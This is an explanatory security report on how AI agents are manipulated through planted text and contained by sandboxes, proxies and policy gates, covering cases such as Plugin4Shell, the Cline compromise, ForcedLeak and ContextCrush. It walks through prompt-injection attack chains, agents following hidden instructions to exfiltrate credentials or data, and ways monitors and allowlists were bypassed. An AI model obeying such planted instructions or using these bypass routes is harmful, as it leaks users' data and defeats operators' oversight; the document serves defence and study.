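AIR found that four major coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) requested the pinned commit from Git but didn't check that they had received it.

A Git branch is a named line of development, and its name can be 40 characters that look like a commit identifier. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that when a name fits both a branch and a commit, Git uses the branch. An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore name a branch after the pinned commit, put different code in it, and make it the default branch. The agent would install the attacker's code and report that it had installed the reviewed version. Gemini CLI fetched the correct commit but then checked out a reference called FETCH_HEAD, so the attack on it used a branch named FETCH_HEAD.

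The attack could also reach plugins people had installed long before. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace moved the pin to a new commit, the agent repeated the faulty step and could pick up the attacker's code without user action. Plugins on these agents inherit the user's permissions, so the attacker would have the same access as the employee running the agent.

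The attacker needed a Git host that allows branch names that look like commit identifiers. Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them, but GitHub rejects them. GitHub cited this protection in its response, but according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, the researchers replied that Copilot also supports repositories hosted elsewhere. A marketplace that accepted only plugins hosted on GitHub would stop the variant that affected three of the agents, but not the one in Gemini CLI.

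The complete fix belongs in the agent and takes about one line of code, which compares the commit the agent actually fetched with the pin and stops if they differ. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) gives the vendors' responses. AIR discovered the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, released on June 16, but didn't mention the fix in the release notes. OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0 and listed the change publicly. Google declined to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program. In late September, Digital Matters could find no fix for Copilot.

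AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons, so it has an interest in alarming people, but the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI support its account of the flaw. Organisations that had reviewed and pinned their plugins were also exposed, because the code on their machines could differ from the version in their approval records.

Even a correctly verified pin covers only the files in the repository. A plugin can include the address of a remote MCP server, and Red Hat Developer (2026) points out that the server's owner can change what it returns without a commit or a review. Approving a version of the plugin therefore doesn't mean approving that content. The operator can only limit what the agent may do after reading it, which is one reason to approve permissions as well as versions. Updates might then install automatically unless they require more permissions, which would need a new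 decision.

### A component must not widen its own authority

Limits on a component are useful only if the component can't change them. A platform can allow such changes by accident, as OpenClaw did through a flaw that let a manipulated model alter the gateway's configuration.

The agent could change the configuration through two operations, config.apply and config.patch. An outdated denylist, a list of settings the agent may not change, guarded both. According to OpenClaw's advisory GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, published on May 5, 2026, the exposed settings included those for command execution, credentials, network proxies, encryption, telemetry addresses, memory indexing, and the operator's own policy controls. The policy controls are the most serious exposure here, because a stranger's email could have led the model to rewrite the policy meant to contain it.

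The allowlist that replaced it "fails closed", which means that the platform refuses anything not on the list. The agent can now change only a few prompt and model settings, and settings for how it responds to mentions in chats. Developers will still forget to update lists, but a setting missing from an allowlist merely annoys a user who wanted the agent to change it. (The agent's remaining control over some prompt settings may still help an attacker keep a manipulated model manipulated, though it no longer extends to the policy.)

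Denylists have failed elsewhere for similar reasons. GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) describes a desktop program for developers who work with coding agents. Git can run commands named in a repository's settings. The program disabled several of these settings but missed one, so an attacker's command could run when a developer viewed the changes to a file. The program's source code already contained a comment identifying the gap.

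The rule lets a component ask for more authority or give some up, but any increase must come from someone entitled to grant it, through a channel the component can't write to.

A skill can also gain authority indirectly. Pirch and colleagues describe a skill that changes the PATH variable, which sets where the computer looks for programs named in commands. The name of a trusted tool could then lead to an attacker's program. The skill's list of permissions would not change, but permission to run that tool would now cover the attacker's program. They recommend that a platform lock its tools in place and record where each came from.

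SkillGuard has a similar problem. It runs through hooks, which users turn on in the agent's configuration file. Its permission list rightly treats changing policies and installing hooks as separate capabilities. But if the platform treated an edit to the configuration file as ordinary file writing, a skill with permission to write files could switch SkillGuard off.

### When one agent asks another

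Delegation gives a component another way around its limits. Suppose the wholesaler splits the work between two agents. The reading agent can read order notes but can't send anything, and the accounts agent can write and email invoices but never reads text from strangers. The reading agent finds the planted note about the bakery's new address and asks the accounts agent to send the invoice there.

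The reading agent has no permission to send mail, yet it has caused an email to be sent. If the accounts agent treats every request from the reading agent as the operator's, the stranger benefits from the accounts agent's full authority. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem again, with a language model as the deputy. A similar problem arises when an agent starts a temporary sub-agent and the platform gives the sub-agent the standard set of tools, including some that the first agent lacked.

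The strictest solution is to let a sub-agent use only permissions that it, its caller and the task all have. This works well for temporary helpers, which need no more permissions than their caller. It is too strict for specialists, because the reading agent could never have a specialist send an invoice.

Pirch and colleagues note that Unix has mechanisms such as sudo that temporarily raise a user's rights for specific tasks. Similarly, the accounts agent could offer one narrow operation that sends the invoice for a given order to the contact on file. The caller supplies the order number and cannot supply an address. This still lets the reading agent do something it couldn't do alone, but the operator has decided exactly what that is.

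To apply either rule, the service at the end needs each call to identify the agent making it, the person that agent ultimately works for, any agents in between, and the task that person approved. The platform has to attach this information outside the text that the model writes, as in the OBPE design.

Even a perfect chain of identities would not reveal the problem in the example, because the reading agent really is working for the operator. The platform would also have to record that the agent had read a stranger's text before making the request. The accounts agent's policy could then refuse a new address from that agent.

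### The Cline compromise

Cline, an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations, suffered an attack in February 2026 that involved this kind of hand-off. In December 2025, its maintainers had added an AI agent to sort the issues that people report on GitHub. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, the primary report on the vulnerability, explains how a stranger could get from an issue to Cline's releases:

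1. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the workflow inserted its title directly into the agent's prompt. The agent had tools for running shell commands and writing files.
2. A title could instruct the agent to install a package whose installation script ran the attacker's code. When Khan tried this on a copy of the repository, Claude ran the code every time.
3. The agent's GitHub token had limited rights, but its workflow shared a cache of stored files with the workflow that published nightly test versions. The attacker's code could fill the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, so that GitHub deleted the legitimate files, and then put malicious ones in their place.
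4. The nightly workflow would load these files at about 2 a.m. UTC and run the attacker's code, which could steal the tokens for publishing Cline.
5. Those tokens could also publish the production version, because the extension marketplaces tied tokens to the publisher, and Cline used a single npm package for both versions of its command-line program.

Neither the person who opened the issue nor the sorting agent had the right to publish anything. The nightly workflow was an ordinary automated program, so only one AI agent took part, but the authority still grew at each hand-off, as it can between agents. The workflow could not detect that its cached files came from a stranger's issue. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) compares the agent's set-up to "giving every GitHub user shell access".

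Khan reported the problem on January 1 and, after several unanswered messages, published it on February 9. Cline removed the workflow within half an hour and began replacing its publishing tokens. But it deleted the wrong npm token, and the management page it checked showed no active tokens. Khan passed on an anonymous warning that stolen credentials still worked, and Cline replied that it had revoked everything.

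On February 17, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It was identical to the previous version except for a script that installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. The release stayed up for about eight hours. The same token could have been used to publish malicious code, but a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), rated the overall impact of this release as low, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the script didn't start its gateway.

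SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker stole the token. Khan's route seems the most likely, because he found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between January 31 and February 3.

Cline no longer keeps a long-lived npm token, and staff now test whether an old credential still works before they consider it revoked. Each release also comes with a cryptographic statement of the source code and workflow run that produced it. This statement would have exposed the February release, which didn't come from Cline's workflow. It would not expose malicious files loaded from the cache during a genuine workflow run, because the statement would name the correct workflow. Cline therefore also no longer uses the cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials.

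## What enforces the limits when the model has been manipulated?

To enforce a limit on an agent, some code has to refuse the calls that exceed it. In a 1972 computer security study for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson called such code a reference monitor and set out three requirements for it. The system must invoke it on every access, the programs it constrains must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse completely.

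Cline gave its issue-sorting agent a token with few rights, but the shared cache offered a way around those limits, so the check wasn't always invoked. OpenClaw's configuration tool let a manipulated model tamper with the policy meant to contain it. A language model that reviews commands fails the third requirement because nobody can work out from its weights which commands it will allow.

### When does a check count as a boundary?

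Nous Research counts only the operating system as a boundary against an adversarial model. It excludes Hermes's approval gate, which compares shell commands with a list of destructive patterns, because the shell is a complete programming language and an attacker can write the same deletion in more ways than any list can cover.

OpenClaw's developers have the same difficulty. *Exec approvals* describes a strict mode that requires approval whenever a command passes code directly to an interpreter, as `python -c` and `node -e` do. OpenClaw also ties each approval to the exact request and, as far as it can, to the local file that the command names. But it doesn't track everything an interpreter may load, so an operator who approves `python report.py` has in effect approved whatever `report.py` imports.

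The claim seems right for Hermes, because by default the model's shell can edit files that the agent's own process loads. It is probably too strong as a general rule. For example, an agent's only tool might take an order number and send that order's invoice to the contact on file. The model can only produce text, and that text can't change the code that looks up the address. This limit holds against a manipulated model even though it is enforced inside the agent's process, but a malicious plugin in the same process could defeat it.

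The claim also leaves a gap, because an operating system controls access to files, processes and network connections but can't check whether Harbour Bakery's invoice is going to Harbour Bakery. A separate program outside the agent's process is a good place for that check, provided that the operating system or the network prevents the agent from bypassing it.

A check that runs outside the model can still be unreliable. Claude Duet, an Anthropic agent that works on people's connected accounts while they are away, has an automated check on whether each action matches the user's intent. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026), both this check and the approval card shown to the user sit outside the model, so nothing the agent reads can answer the card. A separate classifier looks for sensitive information in outgoing messages. An attacker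 can't switch it off, but it is heuristic, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may miss some sensitive information.

### One command and five mechanisms

Suppose the note in the bakery's order has manipulated the model into sending the platform a shell command to run. The command reads the wholesaler's customer list and the access key for its mail service, then uploads both to a server the stranger controls.

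| Mechanism | What it does to this theft | What it leaves open | What must work correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container or operating-system sandbox | Hides files outside the sandbox and can cut off the network | Reading or altering the files inside | The kernel, and the operator's choice of files and network access |
| WebAssembly tool | Offers the tool no way to start a shell | Misuse of addresses and files the tool may use | The WebAssembly runtime and the functions the host provides |
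| Credential injection | Leaves no key in the sandbox to steal | Use of the key while the agent runs | The proxy, which now holds the keys |
| Egress proxy | Refuses the connection to an unknown server | Uploads through permitted servers | The proxy, and a network with no other way out |
| Policy proxy at the tool boundary | Limits what business data the agent received in the first place | Whatever the policy allows, and inference from it | The policy, the translation of each call, and the agent's identity |

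Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* explains that code inside a Linux container gets its own view of the files, running processes and network. In a hardened set-up, the operator removes network access, makes the system files read-only and adds only the folders the job needs. A command that tries to steal a customer list then fails at the upload, because it can't look up the server's address. If the list is in one of those folders, though, the command can still read it, and can corrupt it unless the operator made the folder read-only. Project folders also often contain passwords in files such as `.env`, which an operator may not think of as credentials.

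A container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let code escape the container. gVisor intercepts a program's requests to the kernel and handles most of them itself. Anthropic reports that gVisor barely slows pure computation, roughly halves the speed of simple kernel requests, and slows programs that constantly open and close files by 10 to 200 times. A virtual machine has its own kernel and can be fairly lightweight. Firecracker, a program for running small virtual machines, starts them in under 125 milliseconds.

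Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, restricts commands within the user's existing environment because many developers' tools are hard to reproduce in a container. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that, by default, a command may write inside the project folder and read most of the computer but may not use the network. Two folders inside the project stay read-only so that a command cannot edit the agent's own settings or plant a Git hook, a script that Git later runs automatically. In OpenAI's example of harm that is still possible, the agent could put malicious code in the project's copy of Prettier, a program that tidies source code. If the user's editor runs Prettier whenever a file is saved, the malicious code will run outside the sandbox. The sandbox's protection therefore depends partly on which other programs later run or trust the files that the agent writes.

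IronClaw's WebAssembly tools can call only the few functions that the host supplies, and none of these starts a shell, so an accounting tool built this way could not run the stranger's command itself. But this restricts only that tool's code. If the agent also has an ordinary shell tool, the model can use that to run the command. The design does fit Anderson's third requirement unusually well, because a reviewer has only a few functions to examine.

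### Shell commands or the whole process?

The container above stopped a shell command, but the model could have arranged the theft through another part of the platform. Nous Research therefore distinguishes two ways to isolate Hermes.

With terminal-backend isolation, the agent stays on the host and sends its shell commands to a container or a remote machine. Its tools for reading and writing files run there too, because they are built on the shell. MCP servers, plugins, hooks and skill code remain on the host. According to Nous Research's policy, so does the tool that runs Python code for the model. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes Hermes as able to run that tool in the backend as well, so this may depend on the version. If the wholesaler runs a local MCP server for its accounts, a manipulated model can send that server a request without going through the container, and the server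 will handle it with access to the host's files.

With whole-process wrapping, the operator puts Hermes and everything it starts inside one sandbox. The sandbox can be Hermes's own Docker image or NVIDIA's OpenShell. OpenShell also controls network requests and calls to the language model, and supplies credentials without storing them in the sandbox's files. Nous Research does not support a set-up in which the operator isolates only the shell and relies on that to contain plugins.

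OpenClaw's sandbox, which the operator has to turn on, isolates tools but leaves the gateway on the host. The default Docker profile has no network access, read-only system files and an unprivileged user. OpenClaw checks every folder the operator shares with the sandbox twice, the second time after following any links, so that a link inside a permitted folder can't lead to a forbidden one. A model can't escape the sandbox by asking for a particular command to run on the host. But operators can mark tools as "elevated", and elevated commands bypass the sandbox. OpenClaw's developers call the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary".

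Sandboxing the whole process is harder than it may appear, because every file and service that any part of the agent needs has to be reachable from inside the sandbox. The operator ends up allowing access to the mail account, the model provider and the accounts server, and the code that handles this access then has to check what passes through.

### Keys that the agent can use but not read

A sandboxed invoice agent still has to send mail, which normally requires a key. With credential injection, the agent sends its request without the key, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds the key and forwards the request. The stranger's command therefore can't steal the key by reading files in the sandbox.

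Most web traffic is encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, so an ordinary proxy can't read it or add anything to it. Anthropic gives two solutions. The operator can provide a tool outside the sandbox that makes the authenticated request on the agent's behalf. Or the proxy can decrypt the traffic, add the key and encrypt it again, which requires the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate.

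Platforms can also make the credentials that do enter the sandbox less useful to an attacker. When OpenClaw runs a coding session on a temporary cloud machine, it gives the machine credentials that are created for that job and expire after ten minutes, and calls to the language model go through the gateway. Duet's users type passwords into a form that encrypts them and sends them straight to the browser the agent controls, without passing them through the model.

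None of this prevents misuse during the session, because the proxy will add the key to a request to email the stranger just as it would to any other email request. The proxy also holds all the keys, so a flaw in it is more serious than a flaw in any one sandbox.

### The approved domain that leaked

An egress proxy controls outgoing connections, usually with a list of permitted domains. The stranger's server isn't on the wholesaler's list, so the upload fails even if the command has read everything.

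Operators can easily set up such a proxy in a way that fails Anderson's first requirement. Many programs use a proxy if an environment variable specifies one, but others ignore the variable and connect directly, as Node.js's built-in function for web requests does by default. The check becomes unavoidable only when the sandbox has no other route to the network. Anthropic's sandbox runtime forces traffic through its proxy, but by default the proxy doesn't decrypt that traffic and relies on the domain name that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that code inside the sandbox may be able to name a permitted domain and reach a different one.

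A list of permitted destinations can fail even when it works correctly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes such a failure in Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work. Cowork ran in a virtual machine that could connect to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs in order to work. An outside researcher put a file in the user's folder containing hidden instructions and an access key to the researcher's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic with that key. The proxy let the traffic through because the destination was permitted, and the files went to the researcher's account.

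Anthropic concluded that permitting a domain grants every function available through it. It added a second proxy that decrypts traffic to Anthropic and passes only requests carrying the session's own token. This proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. This placement is a compromise, since code that gained full control of the virtual machine could presumably interfere with the proxy. A check on the host would be harder to interfere with.

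Our wholesaler has the same problem with its mail service. The allowlist has to include the service's domain, which also makes it possible to email the customer list to anyone.

### A proxy that understands the request

Out-of-band policy enforcement (OBPE), the proxy design from Millstone and colleagues, deals with this by translating each call into its business meaning. A call goes through these steps:

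1. The platform attaches the agent's identity, and a connector translates the call into an action, a resource and fields that a policy can refer to.
2. A gate decides to permit the call, deny it, or defer it until somebody outside the agent decides. Every call starts as denied, and only the data owner's policy can make it eligible.
3. The proxy narrows the request if necessary, for example by adding a condition to a search or capping the number of records.
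4. The service carries out the request, using a credential that the agent doesn't hold.
5. On the way back, the proxy drops forbidden records, then forbidden fields, and then masks patterns such as passwords in the remaining text. Only the result reaches the model.

The agent's own policy can never widen what the owner allows. Let S be the owner's policy, A the agent's, C the service credential, and T(X) the set of exchanges that X permits. Millstone and colleagues prove that

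T(S with A) ⊆ T(S),

and every exchange that actually happens lies in T(C) ∩ T(S with A). The proof also shows that the order of the rules makes no difference. It assumes that every call passes through the proxy and that the connector exposes every field the policy needs.

For the wholesaler, the last step is the most useful. The proxy could remove the notes field from orders whenever the agent is preparing invoices, so the stranger's note would never reach the model. But OBPE has no effect on a shell command that connects directly to the internet, so the agent still needs a sandbox whose only network connection is to the proxy.

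In Millstone and colleagues' main comparison, which covered 71 tasks in 35 groups of related scenarios, failures fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The fuller results show where the protection came from by comparing agents that ran with no rules about data, with six written rules in the prompt, and with the same rules plus the proxy.

| Share of trials | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
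| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| The answer contained an exact protected value | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| A forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| The agent fulfilled the request | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| The agent fulfilled permitted work safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The written rules made agents much better at keeping sensitive information out of their answers but changed little else. An agent that withheld a password already had it in its context. When a second model reviewed the answers of one agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, failures still occurred in 58.6% of trials, because the review came after the agent had read the data and made the changes.

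The drop in fulfilled requests mostly reflects the choice of tasks. In 12 of the 71 tasks, the policy was supposed to deny or defer the request, and the grader still counted the refused work as unfulfilled. Agents behind the proxy fulfilled none of those 12. They fulfilled the request in 71.7% of trials on the 54 tasks where the proxy narrowed something, and in 90.0% of trials on the five tasks it should have left alone. An operator would most like to know how often the proxy would interfere with ordinary work, but five tasks are far too few to show that.

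The security result is more robust. With every scenario group weighted equally, the proxy reduced the failure rate by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). Part of the simulated service mishandled searches in 116 trials, but excluding them only changes the reduction to 40.5 points. On 20 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 played an attacker that could rephrase its request for up to 15 turns. It caused a failure in 173 of 231 completed runs without the proxy and 2 of 227 with it.

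A few leaks occurred even though no forbidden field reached the model. In four of 1,065 trials with the full proxy, the agent worked out a protected email address from a person's name and the company's usual format. In another trial, it searched on a hidden field repeatedly and inferred information about it from the number of matches. OBPE didn't prevent these leaks because it controls individual exchanges, and in each case the agent was reasoning from information it was allowed to see.

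Operators also have to supply the connectors. Millstone and colleagues wrote theirs by hand for two services. They cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers declared the structure of their output. For the rest, someone would have to describe the output and keep the description accurate as the server changes.

### A separate limit for each task

OBPE's policies belong to an agent, so the wholesaler's invoice agent would have the same policy for every customer. RuntimeTickets, from Gao and colleagues, gives each task its own limit. Before the run, the platform supplies a "delivery contract" with the approved recipient, a test for what the task should deliver, and a maximum number of sends. A language model reads the contract, the operator's general grant and the skill's instructions, and proposes a ticket. Ordinary code accepts the ticket only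 if it tightens the grant, then tests that it allows a valid delivery to the approved recipient and refuses both an invalid object and a valid object addressed to someone else. After that, the ticket stays fixed.

During the run, a gate at the egress proxy checks every outgoing send e. If r(e) is its recipient, x(e) its content, n(e) its size in sends and N the number already allowed, the gate forwards it only when

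r(e) = s, c(x(e)) is true, and N + n(e) ≤ L.

The gate refuses a send if any condition fails. If it can't evaluate a condition, it holds the send back, which counts as a refusal unless the platform resolves it, perhaps by asking the user. Gao and colleagues describe the gate as a reference monitor, and it comes close to Anderson's description of one because it is a small piece of ordinary code, sits on the agent's only route out, and never reads the text that led to the request. A malicious skill can influence the model that proposes the ticket, but the result can't exceed the operator's grant.

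Gao and colleagues ran malicious skills and their benign counterparts on Hermes and OpenClaw, using models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. They compared the tickets with a fixed list of permitted destinations.

| Defence | Attempted attacks that got through | All malicious runs in which an attack got through | Benign runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 27.5% | 0% |
| Fixed list of destinations | 75.0% | 15.8% | 5.7% |
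| RuntimeTickets | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without a defence, the agents attempted the attack in only about a quarter of the malicious runs, which is why the first two columns differ so much. The fixed list did worst when the attacker sent data to the task's own recipient, because the list allowed this. SkillGuard, which Gao and colleagues tested separately on Claude Code, let attacks through in 22.2% of malicious runs, compared with 33.3% for no defence. It classified shell commands by the type of action, not by where the data went. With RuntimeTickets, benign runs delivered the right output 68.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% without any defence.

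The zeros come from a fairly small test. The 95% interval for the share of benign runs blocked reaches as high as 9.2%, and when each pair of skills counts once, the advantage over the fixed list is no longer statistically clear (p = 0.06). The test also covered only outgoing sends, and the gate wouldn't detect a skill that deletes the wholesaler's files.

A bigger reservation is that the researchers wrote the delivery contracts, which gave the gate the correct recipient, content and number of sends. Software could take the address for an invoice from the contact record, but for a request like "deal with the complaints in my inbox", nobody knows the recipients in advance. The legitimate deliveries were also sent unencrypted so that the gate could read them. Most real services use encryption, so an operator would need a proxy that decrypts the traffic. Otherwise, the gate would hold back the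 invoices along with the attacks.

### How Anthropic contains Claude

Anthropic limits its agents in three ways, depending largely on how well the user can judge what the agent is doing. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code runs on a developer's own computer, with an operating-system sandbox and approval prompts. Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic doesn't expect to evaluate shell commands, so a virtual machine imposes fixed limits.

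Claude Code originally relied on approval prompts alone. Users approved about 93% of them, and Anthropic noticed approval fatigue within weeks. Adding a sandbox reduced prompts by 84%, because most commands could run safely inside it. A later "auto mode" uses a model to approve commands. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses roughly 17% of commands that overstep the agent's authority, so Anthropic recommends using it inside a sandbox and never as a replacement for one.

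Training has made models harder to manipulate. On one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt. Those rates are impressively low for a heuristic check, but still too high to rely on the model's resistance as a security boundary.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt told Claude Code to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the employee had supplied the instructions, there was no third-party text for a classifier to detect. Only a sandbox that hid the credentials file or blocked the upload would have helped.

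Other failures came from doing things in the wrong order. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code acted on a project's files before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In one, Claude Code ran a hook from the project's settings on startup. The trust prompt worked, but it appeared after the hook had run. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to wait for the user's answer before reading those settings.

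Anthropic has used both of the approaches that Nous Research distinguishes, wrapping the whole agent and isolating only its commands, in Cowork. It first ran the entire agent inside a virtual machine, where no outside component had the authority to make exceptions. But Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop onto the host and left only code execution inside. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, which seems fair for the loop as long as the model can act on files only through code in the virtual machine. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers onto the host, which gives up more protection. It now treats them like any other software that a user chooses to install, and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

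Another drawback of the virtual machine was that companies' security software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Across all three products, the widely used components held up and the parts that Anthropic had written itself failed, most notably the list of permitted domains. This is a problem for OBPE and RuntimeTickets, because connectors and content tests are new, custom code that each operator may have to write. General-purpose sandboxes have been attacked and repaired for years, but they can't distinguish one email from another. An operator who wants both a well-tested sandbox and control over individual emails has to add new code on top of the sandbox and keep that code small.

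### What do the platforms do by default?

Few operators will get any of these protections without turning them on, because OpenClaw and Hermes both run commands on the host by default. OpenClaw's documentation confirms that its sandbox is off by default. OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent sandboxing* lists three modes: sandbox nothing, every session except the main one, or everything. Under the second mode, the main session still runs commands on the host.

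OpenClaw's documents have been less consistent about approval prompts. The current default, which its developers call "YOLO" mode, is to run commands without asking for approval. An older copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes this as "now" the default, which suggests that earlier versions were stricter. The documents also differ on what happens when a command needs approval and nobody is available to answer. *Exec approvals* lists a fallback that lets the command run as part of the default set-up, whereas OpenClaw's documentation elsewhere says the command is refused if the operator leaves the setting out. This difference hardly matters while prompts are off, but if an operator turns them on and leaves the agent unattended, it determines whether a command that needs approval can run without it.

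OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* introduces an optional middle course. Commands on the operator's list run immediately, and a reviewing model may approve a single low-risk command that isn't on the list. Anything doubtful goes to a person. The reviewer gets the command, its folder and the names of environment variables, and is told to treat all of it as untrusted. The reviewer is still a model reading text that an attacker may have written, so it is a better heuristic check but not a boundary. The developers say they may make it the default for more users if it proves useful, but they haven't yet.

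Codex's default sandbox blocks network access and limits writing to the project, which shows that stricter defaults are workable, at least for programming.

Updates can also loosen defaults after installation. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes*, one update gave agents default access to other users' transcripts wherever the operator had left the relevant settings blank. After every update, it makes sense to run `openclaw sandbox explain`, which prints where commands will run, and `openclaw security audit`, which reports settings that have drifted.

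## How can protected data leak through permitted actions?

Permissions limit what an agent does, but confidentiality depends on where the data ends up, perhaps several steps later and in different words. The wholesaler's agent, for example, is allowed to read the owner's mail and to send mail. If a planted instruction gets it to forward a supplier's price list to a competitor, the platform checks the read and the send separately and allows both, because neither check connects the text that went out with the text that came in.

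### The confinement problem

The problem is much older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program without the program passing the customer's data to anyone else. Lampson assumed that access control already worked, so the program could read only what the customer had given it, but it could still leak that data. Lampson also noted that a leak generally leaves no evidence, unlike a program doing its job badly, which produces wrong output.

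Lampson sorted the ways out into three kinds:

- Storage, such as a file that the program writes and its owner reads later.
- Legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, which the owner has to receive and which can carry a coded message.
- Covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information. A program can vary how heavily it loads the machine, for example, and another program can measure the slowdown.

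To confine a program, the customer must ensure that the program keeps no data between calls and that any untrusted program it calls is also confined. The customer must also control everything the program puts into the legitimate and covert channels, a rule Lampson called masking. If closing a covert channel is impractical, the customer can limit how much data it carries instead.

A typical agent breaks all of these rules. It keeps memory files, it calls outside services that nobody has confined, and the model writes the emails. Email is a legitimate channel like Lampson's bill, except that it has room for the whole customer list. (The RuntimeTickets gate, which fixes the recipient, tests the content and caps the number of sends, comes fairly close to masking for a single task.)

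### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Few operators can confine an agent that strictly, so two simpler rules that limit which capabilities an agent may combine have become popular. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts the idea into a rule for developers.

| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
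|---|---|---|
| Input | Exposure to text or images that an attacker controls | [A] The agent can process untrustworthy inputs |
| Data | Access to private data | [B] The agent can access sensitive systems or private data |
| Output | Ability to communicate externally in a way that could steal data | [C] The agent can change state or communicate externally |
| Advice | Avoid combining all three | Allow at most two in a session, unless a person or another reliable check supervises |

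Willison interprets external communication broadly to include loading an image from a website and showing the user a link to click, because either web address can contain stolen data.

Meta's rule applies to a session, meaning one context window. A mail agent can meet it by reading mail only from trusted senders, by having no access to private data, or by having a person check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient before it is sent. An agent can also change configuration during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then permanently losing its ability to communicate before it opens any private files.

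In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as safe. An agent without access to private data can still do damage if a stranger can make it change things. The objection seems right, and Meta warns that satisfying the rule isn't enough to protect against other threats, such as excessive privileges or the agent's own mistakes.

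Both rules are easy to apply because they ignore the data itself, but this also makes them imprecise. They treat an agent that could read the payroll but has only opened a public price list the same as one that has just read everyone's salary.

### ForcedLeak and ContextCrush

In *ForcedLeak* (2025), the security company Noma describes an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents. Companies can put a Salesforce form on their websites for potential customers, and the answers go straight into the customer database. Noma's researchers submit a form with instructions hidden in its description field, which accepts 42,000 characters. When an employee later asks the agent to deal with that enquiry, the agent reads the form and follows the instructions. It looks up other potential customers' email addresses and adds an image to its answer. The image's web address contains those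 email addresses, so loading the image sends them to whoever runs the website that hosts it.

The attack needed only permitted steps. Agentforce could read the enquiry, query the database and show images from approved domains. One approved domain had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. Noma reported the problem on July 28, 2025, and published it on September 25. Salesforce regained control of the domain and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, released patches that stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. These fixes block this route for leaking data, but an agent that reads strangers' forms alongside customer records still has the first two parts of the trifecta.

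ContextCrush was a vulnerability in Context7, an MCP server that supplies coding agents with documentation for software libraries. Context7 has a feature for adding custom instructions for the agent. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions*, an advisory crediting Eli Ainhorn of Noma, explains that the server passed these instructions on without sanitising them. A programmer's agent could make a routine request for documentation and receive an attacker's instructions with it. Following those instructions, the agent could read credentials from the programmer's files, send them to an outside service, and delete files.

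Looking up documentation, reading project files and contacting websites are normal work for a coding agent. VulnCheck, which published the vulnerability record on August 18, 2026, gave the Context7 flaw a medium score of 6.4 out of 10. The breakdown is more informative than the total because it separates harm to Context7 itself, rated as none, from potential harm to the systems connected to it, rated as high.

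### How FIDES labels data

Information-flow control labels each piece of data and keeps the label attached as the data moves through a system. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) applied it to agents in FIDES, a Microsoft research system.

Each FIDES label has two parts. The integrity part is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), depending on whether an attacker could have influenced the data. The confidentiality part can be simply public or secret, or it can list the people who may read the data. If the agent produces z from x and y, then z gets the most restrictive combination of their labels, written

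label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y).

For integrity, the result of combining two inputs is untrusted if either input is. For confidentiality, only people who may read both inputs may read the result.

The platform then works as follows:

1. When a tool returns data, the platform labels it. The label can cover the whole result or a single field, such as an email's subject line.
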